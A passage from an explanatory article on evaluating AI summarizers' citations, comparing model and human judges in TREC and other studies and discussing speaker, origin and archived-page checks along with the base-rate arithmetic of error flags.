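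Entailment is also a narrow test of a good citation. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about inertia that cites the script of a science fiction film. The script supports the sentence, so an entailment check passes the citation, even though a physics book would be a better source. The paper's method therefore gives the judge the user's question, the whole answer and all the passages the system retrieved, including those it didn't cite.

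*CiteEval*'s scores had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings of individual statements, where 1 would be perfect. Standard entailment measures reached 0.41 to 0.42. (Rao and colleagues give 0.22 for the entailment measure, but that figure is for whole answers, where *CiteEval* reached 0.67.) The comparison favours *CiteEval* somewhat, because the raters followed guidelines that rewarded credible sources and penalized redundant ones, and entailment checks aren't designed to measure either.

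The largest comparison of human and model judges covered here comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's research competition, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with the institute's human assessors on answers from 45 systems. Both rated whether the first passage cited in each sentence gave it full, partial or no support.

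GPT-4o and the human assessors gave the same rating in 56% of 6,742 cases. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors. On a separate set of 4,165 cases, the assessors saw GPT-4o's rating before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise could be due to assessors deferring to the model.

The assessors also made mistakes. Another person re-rated 537 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o in about half and with the original assessor in about a third. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage, and others may have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists. The 56% figure therefore understates GPT-4o's accuracy.

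Model judges are much better at comparing systems than at judging single citations, because many individual errors cancel out when averaged. GPT-4o ranked the 45 systems in nearly the same order as the assessors did. The following year, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found the same pattern with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model. Its scores tracked human scores well across whole systems but varied more on single topics. That is good enough for a benchmark, but someone falsely accused in an answer needs the judge to be right about a single sentence.

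A related TREC contest used news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. The organizers had to fill in thousands of missing human ratings with GPT-5 Mini, so they tested it on 1,000 citations that people had already rated. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814. When the organizers themselves checked a small sample of the human ratings, they found a similar level of agreement.

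Studies differ on whether AI judges are too lenient or too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model and human researchers agreed on 69% of claims and 75% of citations, and in 85% of the disagreements the model accepted a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported. By contrast, the eight judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of supported citations. The models, instructions and test material differed, so anyone using a judge should first measure its errors on their own material.

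Judges also do worse when they have too much to assess at once. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) took research agents' work, inserted one error into a copy, and asked judges to score both versions. Even the best judges gave the original a higher score less than 55% of the time. This is better than a coin toss because ties counted as failures, but the judges still often missed the error or didn't penalize it. They did better when they assessed small parts separately, which is a good reason to check each attribution on its own.

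### The right speaker and the right company

Automatic checks are weakest when a source only partly supports a sentence, such as one that quotes Amsel accurately but attributes the words to Teale. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024) tested seven measures and found that the best could distinguish full support from none but had trouble recognizing partial support.

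*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* comes closest to directly testing whether judges catch misattributed claims. The researchers altered about 60% of the claims in a report on 25 topics in 19 ways, one of which was to credit something to the wrong person or organization. The judges rejected roughly 86% of these misattributed claims, one of the lowest rates for any kind of alteration.

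That figure may be too optimistic for ordinary use. The researchers left about 40% of the claims unaltered, yet the cited pages supported only 18% of the citations, so many citations failed for reasons unrelated to the alterations. A judge could have rejected a claim with a wrong name because the page lacked some other fact. The test also used only one report, so it probably included few examples of each kind of alteration.

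A dedicated speaker check would find the quoted words on the page, identify the speaker named there, and compare that name with the one in the answer. The second step is difficult when the speaker's name is far from the quotation. Researchers have made good progress on this problem in fiction. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) describes a small model that identifies the speaker of 94.5% of quotations in novels and runs more than 1,000 times faster than large language models.

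It is unclear how well this would work on news. News stories have less unattributed dialogue than novels, but they may call one person "Teale", "the managing director" and "a company spokesman". Even at 94.5% accuracy, the model would name the wrong speaker for 55 of every 1,000 quotations, which could easily be more errors than the summarizer made. A simpler option is to ask a judge a separate question, "Who said these words, according to the page?", before showing it the name in the answer. This should help, but it needs testing.

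Checking the subject can be easier. If an answer says that the regulator fined Brannock Freight, but that name never appears on the cited page, a simple search for it exposes the problem. This would also have worked in the Munich case. The search must use the full name, because "Brannock" alone would match both companies.

Comparing names fails when two people or companies have the same name. The checker then has to compare other details, such as a person's age, job and home town or a company's registration number, and many pages don't give them. When these details are missing, the checker should report the result as "unclear".

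### The original publisher

An origin check has two parts: finding copies of a story and deciding which came first. Software handles the first part well. It can cut each text into short overlapping sequences of words, called shingles, and measure how many two texts share. If $A$ and $B$ are their sets of shingles:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the *Courier* story has 400 words and the *Dispatch* reprints it with a 40-word introduction. With nine-word shingles and no repeated phrases, the original has 392 shingles and the reprint has 432, including all 392 from the original. The overlap is 392/432, or 91%, so the reprint is obviously a copy. If a reporter instead rewrote the story in new words, the two versions would share almost no shingles, and the check would miss that the rewrite was based on the *Courier* story.

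The TREC organizers used a fast version of this method to remove near-duplicates from their document collection, which shrank from about 12.0 million to 11.0 million. They wanted to avoid repetition, not to credit publishers. If a search engine cleans its index this way without checking where an article originated, it could keep the *Dispatch* reprint and discard the *Courier* original.

The overlap in wording between two articles is the same in both directions, so it can't show which was published first. To work that out, a checker needs other clues, such as the publication time, the byline, a credit to a news agency or a note that the story first appeared elsewhere. None of these is fully reliable. A site may change the date when it updates a page, and a reprint may leave out the credit. Publishers could solve much of the problem by marking reprints in a standard way that software can read.

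### Citation by construction

A system can limit what the model can cite instead of checking citations afterwards. The simplest version, suggested by Rao and colleagues, lets the model link only to pages it has opened. This would prevent most invented links, though a page could still disappear later.

Anthropic's Citations API, a service for software developers, returns references to exact character positions in the source documents, according to Onweller and colleagues. Software can then copy the cited passage from those positions, so the model can't invent it, much as GopherCite could not invent its quotations.

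*Attribute First, then Generate*, a 2024 paper by Slobodkin and colleagues, reverses the usual order of writing and citing. The model first selects the relevant passages in the documents and groups them into a plan, with one group for each sentence. It then writes each sentence from its group, which becomes the sentence's citation. This makes it more likely that the model used the source it cites, because the cited passages were in its input when it wrote the sentence.

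Neither design guarantees that the sentence represents the passage fairly. A model could write that Teale admitted the hull was unsafe and point to the exact characters of Amsel's quotation. Selecting passages first could make this error more likely if the selected text begins after Amsel's name. The designs also cannot show whether a supplied document is an original or a reprint.

A system could reduce these errors by storing each passage's speaker and original publisher, then inserting both names from that record instead of letting the model write them. The record would have to be right, so the hard speaker and origin checks would still be necessary, but the system could do them once per page instead of once per answer. A person could also correct a mistake in the record for all later answers.

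### What a flag is worth

Most attributions in a decent summarizer's answers are correct, and this makes even a good checker frustrating to use. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attributions are wrong, and that a checker catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct attributions by mistake:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attributions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct attributions | 98 | 882 | 980 |
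| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags, or about 14%, are right. The checker is still useful for choosing which attributions to review. If each review takes five minutes, checking the flagged attributions takes 9.5 hours, compared with more than 83 hours for all 1,000. About 0.5% of the unflagged attributions are wrong, compared with 2% of the full set. But a system that automatically deleted everything the checker flagged would remove six correct attributions for every wrong one.

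The same checker looks far better when errors are common:

| Wrong attributions per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The last row resembles *AttributionBench*, where half of the claims were unsupported. A score on such a test is a poor guide to how many flags will be right in everyday use. Real judges may also do worse than the invented one. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* reported an 86% catch rate for wrong names and false rejection rates of 18% to 47%. At an error rate of 2%, only about 4% to 9% of such flags would be right. That test was deliberately hard, so these figures are probably too pessimistic.

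Reducing false flags helps reviewers more than catching the last few errors. If the hypothetical checker caught all 20 errors but still flagged 10% of the correct attributions, 17% of its flags would be right. If it still caught only 16 errors but flagged 1% of the correct attributions, about 62% of its flags would be right. The same reasoning applies to checkers used as training rewards.

A second checker can remove many of the false flags, but only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 real errors and 10 of the 98 false flags. More than half of the remaining flags would then be right, but the checkers would miss three more errors. But real models' mistakes overlap. In the disputed TREC cases, ratings from another model, Llama 3.1, matched GPT-4o's far more often than the human assessors'. Combining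 a name search with a model judge may work better than using two similar judges.

Human reviewers also need protection from false flags, because someone who finds that six of every seven flags are wrong will be tempted to dismiss the seventh. It would help if reviewers read the source passage before seeing the checker's result, because the TREC assessors agreed with GPT-4o much more when they saw its ratings first. A person should check the most damaging statements, such as confessions and accusations of crime, even when they aren't flagged, because the four errors that the checker misses could include the one that gets Teale fired.

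### Paywalled and changed pages

All of these checks require the checker to read the page the summarizer used. In the second link test by Rao and colleagues, 7% to 17% of each model's links returned error 403, mostly from academic publishers. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 99.7% were live or blocked, so the page usually exists even though an automatic checker can't read it.

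If a checker treats a page it cannot read as a failure, it will flag correct citations as false, and if it treats the page as a pass, it may miss false ones. A third result, "could not check", avoids both mistakes but leaves those citations for people to check. The best solution is for the summarizer to give the checker the same text it used. If a licence gives the summarizer access to paywalled articles, it should also cover checking.

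Pages also disappear or change. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. If the *Courier* removes Amsel's statement from its page a week after publication, a later check will not find the quotation, even though it was accurate when the summarizer read the page.

A summarizer can solve this by saving the text it used, with the date and time. The saved copy can prove that an answer was faithful to its source, but it shouldn't justify repeating the answer forever. If the *Courier* corrects its story to say that the regulator never fined Brannock Lines, the old answer still matches the saved copy but makes a false claim about the company. An answer that stays in use therefore needs to be checked against the saved text, to see whether the summarizer reported it correctly, and against the current page, to see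 whether the publisher still stands by the story.
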